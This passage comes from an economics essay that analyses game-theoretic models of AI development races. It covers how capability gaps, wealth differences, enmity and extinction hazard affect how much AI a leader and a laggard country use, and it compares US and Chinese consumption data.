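In Jones's simple model, counting future people does not change how cautious a planner should be, even though extinction would prevent all their lives. Future people share in the gains as well as the losses, which is also why population and patience make no difference. The 46.9 years in our example would not change either, provided that the gap between the two countries persists.

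The result changes if future people would have become rich without AI, because they would then, like the outsiders, have much to lose and little to gain. In Jones's second model, consumption also grows without AI. If γ is above 1 and AI does nothing for health, the acceptable risk in this model falls towards zero as the planner's effective discount rate does. This holds even if AI would deliver unlimited consumption immediately, because the benefit to each person is finite while the future at stake has no limit.

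AI might also let people live longer or have more children. In Jones's example, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling life expectancy doubles the population. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50% for that doubling. In an extension of Jones's model, population growth caused by AI directly offsets the hazard. If each year of AI use enlarged the population by 0.5%, the 1% hazard would count as 0.5%, and under log utility the leader would want 140 years of AI use instead of 40. This result treats additional people as a benefit in themselves, so a planner who cared about average welfare would still want 40 years.

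Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer another reason future people might want faster progress. A society that moves quickly spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. They allow for exceptions when policy fails badly or when acceleration itself adds to the risk, and an AI race could involve both. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive today and leaves the effects on later generations for future work.

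### When a race can help

Under log utility, a rich leader that fears no rival stops using AI at 40 years, 6.9 years before the head-count optimum. It ignores both the risk it imposes on the laggard's people and the growth it brings them, and at that point the growth is worth more to them. By head count, a race that pushed AI use past 40 years would therefore be better than the leader's own choice until AI use reached 54.2 years. With γ = 2, the leader stops at 4.5 years, and a race would have to go beyond 28.1 years to do worse.

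The size of the possible improvement depends on γ. Moving from 40 to 46.9 years is worth as much to the head-count planner as removing a 0.25% risk of extinction. Moving from 4.5 to 13.7 years with γ = 2 is worth as much as removing a 6.8% risk.

The policy implications differ in models where competitors already use too much AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), private investors choose how much AI capacity to install and ignore some of its effects on wages and on a shared risk, so a small coordinated cut in capacity can raise human welfare. In our example, the same cut by an unthreatened leader would lower welfare measured by head count.

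The leader's choice may not reflect its people's wishes to begin with. A commenter in a 2020 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection that such models treat policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If those entrepreneurs set the leader's AI use, it may already exceed 40 years, leaving less room for a race to help.

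The case for some racing also depends on who benefits. If the third country counts toward social welfare but doesn't share in the growth, the optimum under log utility is 23.9 years of AI use. The leader's 40 years already exceeds that, so any race makes things worse. With γ = 2, the optimum is 11.7 years, still well above the leader's 4.5.

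## The race when only capability differs

Suppose the two countries are equally rich, so each would stop after 40 years of AI use if it had no rival, but one has a head start in capability. How far the leader has to go to stay ahead depends on the size of its head start.

### Winning by taking less care

Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and let it choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth zero to everyone. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

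When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the laggard can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning this way gives the laggard about s − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The laggard therefore does better by overtaking when es is greater than Δ. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, or takes full precautions if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

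The leader protects its lead by being careless, which makes its AI less likely to work. The laggard then gains less by taking the leader's place, but the extra risk it must accept to overtake is still Δ.

The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At this value, the most and least capable teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as a team could gain by giving up all safety.

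| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams raise the risk in this case. A smaller μ also raises it, because taking less care then has a larger effect on who wins. When μ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

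The risk also depends on what teams know about capabilities. A team that knows nothing about them can't tell whether the race is close, so it chooses a moderate level of safety. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety whenever the second team is close behind. Total ignorance is always the safest case, but either of the other two can be the most dangerous. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public.

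Additional teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In this case, only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Teams can influence enmity more easily than the other factors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which firms can pledge beforehand to give part of the winner's profits to good causes. If every firm values those causes as much as its own profits, pledging half the winner's profits halves the effective enmity. In the example above, this would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

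### Adding growth

Currie's version of the 2013 model replaces safety with AI use, so that taking risks also brings growth. The country with the higher sum of initial capability and AI use wins, and the leader wins ties. The winner's AI use sets the risk and growth for both countries, while the loser's use affects neither. The loser also loses a share b of its consumption.

Whatever use a₂ the laggard chooses, the leader prefers winning to losing, because it can win with a₂ − Δ, which is less risky than letting the laggard win, and it avoids losing 30% of its consumption. Its best response is its preferred use of 40 years if that is enough to win, and a₂ − Δ if it isn't.

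The laggard has to decide whether overtaking is worth the extra risk. If the leader uses a and the laggard accepts defeat, the laggard's expected utility is

e^(−σa) · (ū + ga + ln(1 − b)),

where ū is utility at initial consumption, 6 for both countries here, and ln(1 − b) is the utility lost through defeat, −0.36 at the baseline. To win, the laggard must use slightly more than a + Δ. In Currie's calculation the extra use adds risk but no consumption, so winning yields

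e^(−σ(a+Δ)) · (ū + ga).

The risk the leader has already imposed, e^(−σa), appears in both expressions and cancels out. The laggard is indifferent when

(ū + ga)(1 − e^(−σΔ)) = −ln(1 − b).

The left side is what the laggard loses by taking the extra risk, and the right side is what it gains by winning. Solving for a gives the deterring use:

a = −ln(1 − b)/(g(1 − e^(−σΔ))) − ū/g.

The leader chooses the larger of its preferred use, 40 years, and the smallest use that deters the laggard. If 40 years is enough to deter the laggard, the leader chooses 40. If it isn't, the leader would lose by choosing less than the deterring use, and choosing more would take it further past the 40 years it prefers.

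With a gap of 1.8, the leader uses AI for 140 years instead of 40. The survival probability falls from 0.67 at 40 years to 0.25, and the survivors' consumption is more than a million times its starting level. Yet the winner's expected utility is only 4.9 and the loser's 4.8. Both would have had 6 if nobody had used AI, and the leader would have had 6.7 if it could have stopped at 40 years.

The race has no effect on AI use once the gap reaches 3.6, because 40 years is then enough to deter the laggard. Currie also derives an approximate threshold of b/g, which is 3 at the baseline, and suspects that it has an intuitive explanation. One explanation is that Δ years of ordinary growth would raise consumption by about gΔ. When this equals b, the laggard gains about as much per unit of risk from overtaking as the leader gains from ordinary AI use, so both stop finding the risk worthwhile at the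 same level of consumption.

The required gap depends heavily on enmity. It is 1.1 if the loser forfeits 10% of its consumption, 7.2 if it forfeits half, and 26 if it forfeits 90%. Currie argues for a low value of enmity, partly because Japan, which lost the Second World War, had a GDP per head about 77% of the American level by 1980. This is weak evidence, because other defeated countries fared much worse and Japan was also poorer than the United States before the war.

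### Why the laggard gives up

The hazard is constant, so each further year of AI use is no more dangerous than the last. With a gap of 1.8, overtaking reduces the laggard's chance of survival by 1.8%, however far the leader has gone. The laggard therefore never reaches a point where rising danger makes it give up.

The value of winning falls as both sides get richer, which corresponds to lower enmity in the 2013 model. At the start, losing 30% of its consumption reduces a country's utility by 5.9%. The same loss reduces utility by 3.6% after 40 years of AI use and by 1.8% after 140 years, when avoiding it is no longer worth the risk.

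This also explains why faster growth makes the race safer. If g were 20% instead of 10%, the countries would reach the same level of consumption in half the time. The deterring use would fall from 140 years to 70, and the survival probability would double to 50%.

Currie doubts that real deterrence works mainly in this way and expects that rising risk would matter more. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to AI use, at a rate that leaves the total risk after 40 years unchanged. The leader's preferred use is then 24 years, and it has to go to 40 to deter a laggard that is 1.8 behind. The race still raises AI use by two-thirds, but that is far less than the jump from 40 to 140. (Currie's own formula for this case gives 395 years, because it lets the loser keep 70% of the winner's utility instead of 70% of the winner's consumption.)

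The results also depend on log utility, under which consumption must grow a millionfold before the laggard stops caring about a 30% loss. With γ = 2, the same gap leads to 12.7 years of AI use, compared with the 4.5 the leader prefers, and an 88% probability of survival.

### Does catching up add growth?

Currie's definition of the payoffs doesn't quite match the calculation. By the definition, the winner's consumption depends on all the AI it has used, so a laggard that wins with a + Δ should consume e^(g(a+Δ)). In the calculation it consumes only e^(ga), because of the shared-frontier assumption that the laggard's extra use lets it catch up with the leader but adds no consumption.

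Under the alternative, the own-growth assumption, the extra use raises the laggard's consumption like any other. Its expected utility from winning is then e^(−σ(a+Δ)) · (ū + ga + gΔ), and the deterring use gains a third term:

a = −ln(1 − b)/(g(1 − e^(−σΔ))) − ū/g + Δ/(e^(σΔ) − 1).

For small gaps, the new term is close to 1/σ, or 100 years. With a gap of 1.8, the use needed to deter the laggard rises from 140 to 239 years, and the survival probability falls from 25% to 9%. The gap at which the leader's preferred use is enough to deter the laggard rises from 3.6 to about 29.

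The required gap rises so much because near 40 years the benefit of growth almost exactly offsets the hazard. Going 1.8 years past that point lowers the laggard's expected utility by less than 0.02% and lets it avoid a 3.6% loss.

The table shows AI use in the race under both assumptions, with the survival probability in brackets.

| Capability gap | Log utility, shared frontier | Log utility, own growth | γ = 2, shared frontier | γ = 2, own growth |
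|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 298 years (5%) | 398 years (2%) | 18.4 years (83%) | 20.3 years (82%) |
| 1.8 | 140 years (25%) | 239 years (9%) | 12.7 years (88%) | 15.8 years (85%) |
| 5 | 40 years (67%) | 111 years (33%) | 4.5 years (96%) | 9.1 years (91%) |
| 10 | 40 years (67%) | 73 years (48%) | 4.5 years (96%) | 5.0 years (95%) |
| 30 | 40 years (67%) | 40 years (67%) | 4.5 years (96%) | 4.5 years (96%) |

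A wider gap makes the race safer in every column, but how much safer depends on the assumption used. A five-year lead makes the leader safe from a challenge under one assumption, while under the other it results in almost three times as much AI use as the leader wants.

The better assumption depends on how the laggard catches up. If it skips tests and safeguards, the extra risk gives it no additional technology, and the shared-frontier assumption fits. That assumption is also closer to the 2013 model, where the prize is the same however a team wins. If the laggard catches up by using more AI in its economy, the own-growth assumption fits better. Real cases probably fall in between. If half of the extra use added growth, the deterring use at a gap of 1.8 would be about 190 years.

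### Other equilibria

The equilibrium isn't unique, although Currie says it is. Under the original formula with a gap of 1.8, suppose the leader uses AI for 200 years and the laggard uses it for 201.8. The two totals are equal, so the leader wins. The leader can't use less without losing, and doesn't want to use more. The laggard could win by using slightly more, but at this level of consumption winning isn't worth the risk. Neither country gains by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium too. The same argument works for any higher number of years.

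Even when the gap is wide, the laggard's choice can force the leader to use AI for longer than it prefers. With a gap of 5, the leader's preferred 40 years is enough to deter the laggard, but the leader still has to use AI for 100 years if the laggard chooses 105. The 2013 model has the same problem, but to a lesser degree because safety can't fall below zero. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, any safety level for the leader between 0.2 and 0.4 is an equilibrium if the laggard chooses a safety level just low enough to tie.

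We can rule out the extra equilibria by looking at whether the laggard's high bid could ever be a good idea. Compare 201.8 years with 141.8, which would tie with a leader at the deterring use of 140:

- If the leader uses 200 years or more, the laggard loses with either bid, and its payoff is the same.
- If the leader uses between 140 and 200, the higher bid wins a race that the laggard would be better off losing.
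- If the leader uses less than 140, both bids win, but the higher one carries 60 more years of unwanted risk.

The higher bid never does better and sometimes does worse, so it is weakly dominated. The bid of exactly 141.8 is also weakly dominated, by slightly lower bids. But if countries choose their AI use in small steps, exactly one equilibrium without dominated bids remains, and it approaches the deterring use as the steps get smaller. Currie's formula therefore holds only with this extra condition.

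How convincing the condition is depends on what the leader believes. A high bid does the laggard no harm if it is sure to lose, and a leader that believes a rival's ambitious plans might respond to them. Here the laggard has no reason to provoke such a response, since both countries already have far more AI than they want at 140 years. A much poorer laggard might want the leader to go further.

### When rivals can see each other stop

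In Currie's model, each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that the leader must commit first and the laggard sees its choice. With a capability gap of 1.8, the leader gets an expected utility of 4.9 if it deters the laggard. If it gives up, the laggard wins with 41.8 years of AI use, and the leader gets 6.3 despite losing 30% of its consumption. Under the shared-frontier assumption, a leader less than about 2.6 ahead does better by letting the laggard win.

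When both choose at the same time, the leader can't do this. If it expected the laggard to choose 41.8, it would want to win with 40, and the laggard would then want to overtake it.

If the leader could pause and later resume, it might not need to give up either. It could stop at 40 years, watch the laggard, and continue only if the laggard came close. The laggard would know that the leader prefers staying ahead to losing, so it would have little reason to try to catch up. But the leader would have to notice the laggard's progress before losing its lead.

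Fudenberg and Koh study what two firms that start out equal can achieve by watching each other. Currie's formula gives no finite answer when firms start out equal. Both firms advance at the same speed, and the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. A firm that stops can't restart, and the other sees immediately that it has stopped.

When the firms differ only in capability, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, and the upper limit is where a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm goes too far because it keeps expecting to pull ahead. Once the technology reaches the upper limit, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither has a reason to go on.

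In one of their examples, the total prize grows by 30% with each unit of technology, and the firms divide it according to how advanced they are. With a hazard that starts at 0.2 and rises by 40% per unit, the lower limit is 1.9 units and the upper limit is 3.5. Doubling the hazard reduces them to 0.9 and 1.7. If the hazard in this example never rose and started low enough, the model would set no upper limit on how advanced the firms could become.

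The result also depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If the delay is long, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If the delay is short, firms may still go past the upper limit, because each would like the other to stop first. The average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

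Competitors tolerate longer delays when the technology is more dangerous. In another example, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time when the hazard is 1 per unit, and longer than 35 units when the hazard is 2.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

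Faster news can make things worse at moderate levels of trust, because a firm can then keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. For example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3 units of time, they can agree to stop together. Between 0.6 and 2.3, each would rather wait for confirmation, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will quickly follow.

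This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest. In their model, teams learn about capabilities, which tells them how close the race is, but they can't see or respond to a rival stopping. A monitoring system that reported both capabilities and whether a rival had stopped could make the leader more nervous about its lead while making it easier for both sides to stop.

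These results are all for equal firms. A laggard with little chance of winning gives up less by stopping, while a leader that stops may lose its lead, so the two may need different amounts of trust.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much more pessimistic. It claims that the size of a catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, because both sides suffer the catastrophe no matter which one causes it.

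In its model, the first player to deploy advanced AI incurs a cost I. The AI is safe with probability π, in which case the first player receives the whole prize V in a strict winner-takes-all race. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose D. The expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first and −(1 − π)D for the player that waits. The difference is πV − I, which does not depend on D.

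Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and the prize is worth 30. Deploying gives an expected loss of 6, but being beaten gives an expected loss of 20, so each player hurries to deploy. If D is 1,000, the losses are 186 and 200, so the difference is still 14. The paper calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With D at 100, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and a larger D raises its upper limit.

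The algebra is right, but it assumes that a player who waits will be beaten by a rival whose AI is equally dangerous. If the rival would also wait, waiting gives zero, which is better than losing 6. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, develops this point. If building AI alone gives a player W with probability 1 − q and a loss of D with probability q, neither player wants to break a mutual pause once q exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, this threshold is 10%. Mutual racing is also still an equilibrium, so each side needs to be confident that the other will pause.

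*Strategic Preemption* replies to a similar argument by saying that its model describes a race already under way, in which players take the rival's acceleration for granted. Some rivals may indeed accelerate regardless, but that is an assumption about their behaviour and doesn't follow from the catastrophe being shared. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop in the middle of a race, and a higher hazard makes them stop earlier. They also quote Amodei's remark that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get, which suggests that the difficulty lies in assurance.

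The cancellation also requires the two players' AI to be equally safe. Suppose the laggard must take less care to deploy first, so its AI is safe with probability 0.7, while the leader's is still safe with probability 0.8. With the same prize and cost, the laggard gains 11 − 0.1D by deploying first. It should race if D is 100 but not if D is 120, so its choice now depends on the size of the catastrophe.

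This is close to what happens in Currie's model. The risk that the leader has already imposed cancels out, but the additional risk from overtaking does not. With a gap of 1.8 under the shared-frontier assumption, doubling the hazard to 2% reduces AI use in the race from 140 years to 41 and raises the survival probability from 25% to 44%. Both countries are still worse off than at 1%, and neither would want any AI use at 2% if it had no rival. From about 3.4% upwards, the laggard no longer gains from racing, and neither country uses AI. The hazard has this effect only if the countries know about it.

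How much a larger catastrophe discourages a challenger depends on the capability gap. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the additional risk from overtaking does too, and the level of use needed to deter a challenger grows without limit, whatever the hazard. *Strategic Preemption* assumes equal players from the start, which is the case where a larger catastrophe discourages a challenger least.

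## The race when the laggard is also poorer

A laggard gives up once it is rich enough that winning no longer justifies the extra risk. This decision depends on its own level of consumption, so a laggard that starts out poorer takes longer to reach that point, and the leader has to use more AI to deter it.

The change to the model is small. After a years of AI use by the leader, the laggard consumes c₂e^(ga), where c₂ is its initial consumption and the leader's is 1. Under log utility and the shared-frontier assumption, in which catching up adds no growth, the laggard is indifferent between winning and losing when

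(ū + ln c₂ + ga)(1 − e^(−σΔ)) = −ln(1 − b).

The deterring use is therefore higher than for an equally rich laggard by

ln(1/c₂)/g

years. This comes to 6.9 years if the laggard consumes half as much as the leader and 13.9 if it consumes a quarter. The addition is the same for every γ, and also under the own-growth assumption, in which catching up does add growth. In each case, poverty only delays the moment when the laggard reaches a given level of consumption.

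The leader has to respond only if the AI use needed to deter the laggard exceeds the use the leader prefers. With a capability gap of 30 under the own-growth assumption, an equally rich laggard gives up at 39.5 years, so the leader can stop at the 40 it prefers. If the laggard has half the leader's consumption, the leader must go to 46.4 years, and the survival probability falls from 67% to 63%. If the laggard has a quarter, the leader must go to 53.4 years, and survival falls to 59%. With γ = 2, a laggard with half the leader's consumption makes no difference, but one with a quarter raises AI use from 4.5 years to 11.2 and lowers survival from 96% to 89%.

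These increases are not clearly bad. Going from 40 to 53.4 years lowers the expected utility of the leader's people by less than 1% and benefits the laggard's people. If everyone counts equally, 53.4 years is slightly better than 40, because the break-even point is 54.2 years.

In a close race, the capability gap matters more than the wealth gap. Under the shared-frontier assumption, with a capability gap of 1.8, the leader needs 140 years to deter an equally rich laggard and 154 years to deter one with a quarter of the leader's consumption.

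### When the poorer country is also further behind

In these examples the capability gap stays fixed while the laggard gets poorer. Currie lets both change together by assuming that c₂ = e^(−gΔ), so that the gap equals the years of AI-driven growth separating the two countries' consumption. A laggard with a gap of 10 then has 37% of the leader's consumption, and one with a gap of 30 has 5%. The deterring use becomes

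a = −ln(1 − b)/(g(1 − e^(−σΔ))) − ū/g + Δ.

The new formula is exactly the old one plus Δ, which Currie finds curious. This follows from the assumption, which makes ln(1/c₂)/g equal to Δ.

Widening the gap now makes overtaking riskier, which lowers the deterring use, but it also makes the laggard poorer, which raises it by one year per unit of gap. At the baseline values and a gap of 1.8, the added risk lowers the deterring use by about 110 years per unit, so the laggard's poverty hardly matters. The leader needs 142 years of use to deter the laggard instead of 140, and the gap at which it can stop at its preferred 40 years rises from 3.6 to a little under 4.

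Currie concludes that a wider gap still generally makes the race safer, except for extreme parameter values. For an exception, the deterring use must be rising with the gap, and it must also be above both zero and the leader's preferred use. The draft gives the first condition as

1 + σQ·D/(1 − D) > 0,

where D is e^(−σΔ) and Q is the first term of the formula above. Every quantity here is positive, so the condition would always hold. The plus sign should be a minus, as the draft's own derivative shows. At the baseline values, the corrected conditions require a gap of about 94. If the leader's people consume $40,000 a year, the laggard's would then consume about $3.

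An exception in which the laggard is less poor requires different parameters. With growth of 2% per year of AI use, enmity of 0.5, ū of 2 and the hazard still at 1%, widening the gap from 70 to 80 raises AI use in the race from 38.8 to 42.9 years. The wider gap also lowers the laggard's initial consumption from 25% to 20% of the leader's.

This example is extreme in several ways. Overtaking adds at least a 50% chance of killing everyone. The leader wants no AI, because a year of life there is worth two years of consumption and g/σ is only 2, so the race causes every year of use. A year of life in the laggard is worth 0.6 years of consumption at the first gap and 0.4 at the second, both below 1, the lowest value that makes sense.

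The formula also needs a correction here because it assumes that the laggard stops as soon as it is ahead. An equally rich laggard would do so, because the leader has already gone at least as far as either country wants. A poorer laggard may want to continue. In the example with a gap of 70, it would continue for another 31 years after overtaking. This makes winning more attractive, so the leader actually needs 42.3 years at a gap of 70 and 46.9 at a gap of 80.

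With this correction, the example also works without such a low value of life. If ū is 2.5, a year of life in the laggard is worth 1.1 years of consumption at a gap of 70 and 1.0 at a gap of 75, and AI use still rises, from 17.3 years to 19.5. At the baseline values, the gap needed for an exception falls from 94 to 73, but that still implies consumption of only about $26 a year. No country is that far behind. The lowest consumption per head in the World Bank's *International Comparison Program 2021 Global Highlights* is $689, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is 1.3% of the American figure and corresponds to a gap of 43.

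The exceptions are much less extreme with γ = 2. At the baseline rates and enmity, the leader's AI use in the race is lowest, at 8.2 years, when the gap is about 6 and the laggard has 54% of the leader's consumption. At a gap of 12.5, the laggard has 29% of the leader's consumption and the leader uses AI for 10.6 years. This laggard is not an absurd case, since its people still value a year of life at a full year of consumption.

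Poverty adds one year per unit of gap for any γ. But with γ = 2, the benefit of winning shrinks quickly as consumption grows, so a few extra years of AI use deter even a close rival. Widening the gap can therefore save the leader only a few years, and the effect of poverty soon outweighs the saving. Currie mostly uses log utility to simplify the algebra and says that the results carry over to higher γ, but this one does not.

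### What the laggard gains by overtaking

Currie's version also makes two incompatible assumptions about AI use. When it links consumption to capability, it assumes that Δ years of AI use would raise the laggard's consumption to the leader's level. But when the laggard uses AI for those extra Δ years to overtake, it assumes that the laggard's consumption doesn't rise, so the laggard wins the race with only a quarter of the consumption that the leader would have had.

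Under the own-growth assumption, a laggard that overtakes gets the growth as well. Its consumption becomes c₂e^(g(a+Δ)), which equals e^(ga), the amount the leader would have had by winning. If the laggard loses, it stays poor and also suffers the loss from defeat, which leaves it with (1 − b)c₂e^(ga). Setting its expected utilities from winning and losing equal gives a deterring use of

a = (−ln(1 − b)/g + Δ)/(1 − e^(−σΔ)) − ū/g.

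This is the same formula as for equally rich countries, but with higher enmity. When c₂ is 0.25, a laggard that loses consumes 17.5% of what it would have consumed by winning, instead of 70%. The laggard therefore behaves like an equally rich country facing enmity of 0.825.

Consumption might instead depend only on how advanced AI is, regardless of how rich a country was at the start. Both countries would then consume e^(ga), except that the loser would forfeit 30%. Because c₂ drops out, the deterring use is the same as for an equally rich laggard. For this to hold, AI would have to transform both economies so thoroughly, and spread so easily between them, that today's poverty no longer affected consumption.

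The table compares the three versions under log utility, with the survival probability in brackets.

| Capability gap (laggard's initial consumption) | Currie's version | Overtaking also brings growth | Consumption follows AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (0.84) | 142 years (24%) | 241 years (9%) | 140 years (25%) |
| 5 (0.61) | 40 years (67%) | 116 years (31%) | 40 years (67%) |
| 13.9 (0.25) | 40 years (67%) | 75 years (47%) | 40 years (67%) |
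| 25.6 (0.08) | 40 years (67%) | 69 years (50%) | 40 years (67%) |
| 40 (0.02) | 40 years (67%) | 72 years (49%) | 40 years (67%) |

When overtaking also brings growth, AI use falls as the gap widens, reaches a minimum of about 69 years at a gap of about 26, and then rises again. Even this minimum is above the 40 years the leader prefers.

To see why, suppose the leader stops at 40 years. The laggard must use AI for 40 + Δ years to overtake. It would choose the same amount without a rival, because it starts Δ years of growth behind and wants to stop at the same level of consumption. Overtaking also avoids the loss from defeat, so the laggard will overtake however wide the gap is. This holds for any γ, and even without enmity. If defeat caused no loss and c₂ were 0.25, the leader would still need to use AI for 47 years to deter the laggard.

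The result depends on how poor a losing laggard remains. With a gap of 13.9, the leader could stop at 40 years if the loser ended up with at least 27%, rather than 17.5%, of what it would have consumed by winning. So the race might add nothing to AI use if AI helped poor countries catch up even moderately, whoever won.

The gap at which AI use is lowest depends heavily on γ. The next table gives the results when overtaking brings growth, including the intermediate case γ = 4/3.

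| | Log utility | γ = 4/3 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's preferred use | 40.0 years | 11.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Lowest AI use in the race | 69.1 years | 25.4 years | 14.0 years |
| Capability gap at that point | 25.6 | 11 | 6 |
| Laggard's initial consumption at that point | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

If a laggard's consumption is below the level in the last row, falling further behind makes the race more dangerous. This applies only to very poor countries under log utility, but to any laggard with less than 55% of the leader's consumption when γ = 2.

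By head count, the race still improves on the leader's own choice when γ = 2 and c₂ = 0.25, because 16.8 years is below the break-even point of 28.1. Under log utility, the race does harm, because 75 years is well above the break-even point of 54.2.

### The United States and China

The best available measure of how well people live in different countries is actual individual consumption. It includes what households buy and what governments provide to individuals, such as schooling and healthcare, and can be adjusted for price differences. The most recent worldwide comparison, which the World Bank coordinates, is for 2021 and puts consumption at $52,654 per person in the United States and $9,286 in China (OECD 2024). China's consumption per person was 17.6% of the American level, up from 15.7% in 2017. At 10% growth, it would take 17.4 years to close the gap.

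GDP per head gives a smaller difference. China's was 28.7% of the American level, which corresponds to 12.5 years. But according to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, high GDP per head can reflect investment, exports and collective government spending as well as people's living standards. China accounted for 30% of the world's investment in 2021 but only 13% of its consumption.

Yu and Guo, of the CF40 Institute in China, look at household spending alone. For 2023, they put Chinese consumption per head at 8.8% of the American level at market exchange rates and 17.1% after adjusting for prices. They think even the second figure is too low, because the official comparison overstates Chinese prices. It implies, for example, that clothes and shoes cost 35% more in China than in the United States.

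Yu and Guo therefore count what people consume. China's food supply provides 90% as many calories per person as America's, and its city dwellers have about 62% as much living space as Americans, but people in China buy fewer than half as many cars per person. Yu and Guo conclude that Chinese consumption is at least 40–50% of the level in Japan, Germany and France, whereas the price-adjusted figures give 29–35%. Raising the figure for China relative to America by the same proportion would put Chinese consumption at roughly 21–26% of the American level. But these counts ignore differences in quality, which probably makes China look richer than it is.

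A laggard with a quarter of the leader's consumption therefore slightly overstates China's relative consumption. Under log utility, the choice of measure matters little if overtaking brings growth and the capability gap matches the consumption gap. AI use in the race lasts 69 years with the 8.8% figure, 71 with 17.6%, and 77 with the ratio of GDP per head.

Whether falling further behind makes the race safer or more dangerous depends more on γ. Under log utility, China is not yet poor enough to reach the turning point, so falling further behind would make the race slightly safer. With γ = 4/3, China is past the turning point, and AI use in the race is 26.8 years, compared with the minimum of 25.4. With γ = 2, AI use is 18.7 years, but this figure is unreliable because γ = 2 implies that a year of life in China is worth only about a quarter of a year's consumption.

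All these figures assume that China is as far behind in AI as it is in consumption, and there is little reason to expect that. Currie's second model, in which countries choose how much to spend on AI and safety, does not assume this. It sets the leader's advantage in the cost of computing power at 1.6 to 1, based on the United States and China, whose consumption per head differs by 5.7 to 1. The two ratios measure different things, but they show that a country can easily be much closer to the leader in AI than in living standards.

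If the laggard instead has China's relative consumption but a capability gap of only 1.8, then under the shared-frontier assumption its poverty raises AI use in the race from 140 years to 157 with log utility, and from 30 to 47 with γ = 4/3. In the second case, the survival probability falls from 74% to 62%. So a poor country that is close behind in AI is more dangerous than a rich country with the same AI capability or an equally poor country that is much further behind.

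### Whose consumption a government acts on

The wealth effect influences a race only if governments act on their citizens' consumption, and a government that wants to do so must still decide which citizens to consider. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households’ Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025*, consumption per head was 35,869 yuan in urban areas and 20,259 yuan in rural areas. At 10% growth, that difference amounts to 5.7 years of AI use. A government that considered mainly urban residents would therefore be easier to deter than one that gave rural residents full weight.

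The people who decide are rarely poor. If officials in both countries live equally well and decide with their own lives in mind, c₂ is effectively 1 however poor the laggard's population is. For a laggard with a capability gap of 17.4, this would lower the deterring use from 71 years to 54 under log utility and the own-growth assumption. A government that cared mainly about the survival of the state would also have no special reason to gamble just because its citizens were poor.

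China's economic policy gives some reason to doubt that raising consumption is its government's overriding aim. Yu and Guo report that households consume 39.1% of GDP in China and 70.3% in Mexico, which has a similar GDP per head. If China moved to Mexico's share without reducing its GDP, consumption per head would rise by 80%. This equals the gain from 5.9 years of AI-driven growth, without any risk of extinction. A government that wanted consumption as badly as the model's laggard does would surely try this before accepting that risk.

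The comparison shows that a country's low consumption can be partly a result of policy. When it is, low consumption is a poor guide to how much risk the government will accept to raise it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because investment can raise consumption later, a rapid shift towards consumption could slow growth, and low household consumption may also reflect people's own saving.

Faster growth makes the race in the model safer, but Currie finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by promising enough growth for everyone. If such a promise would fail because governments care more about power or security than consumption, poverty would also give a laggard less reason to race.

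Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth also depends on governments acting on what their citizens would pay for safety. Governments may respond more readily when citizens can see the danger and vote on it. The effect of poverty on a race is therefore probably weaker than the formulas imply, but we can't tell how much weaker from the difference in consumption between two countries.

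## Racing to make the leader use more AI

A laggard that expects to lose still cares how much AI the leader uses, because in Currie's model the winner's AI use sets the growth and the risk for both countries. If the laggard is poor, it may want the leader to take more risk for growth than the leader would choose to. It might then race in the hope that the leader will use more AI to stay ahead.

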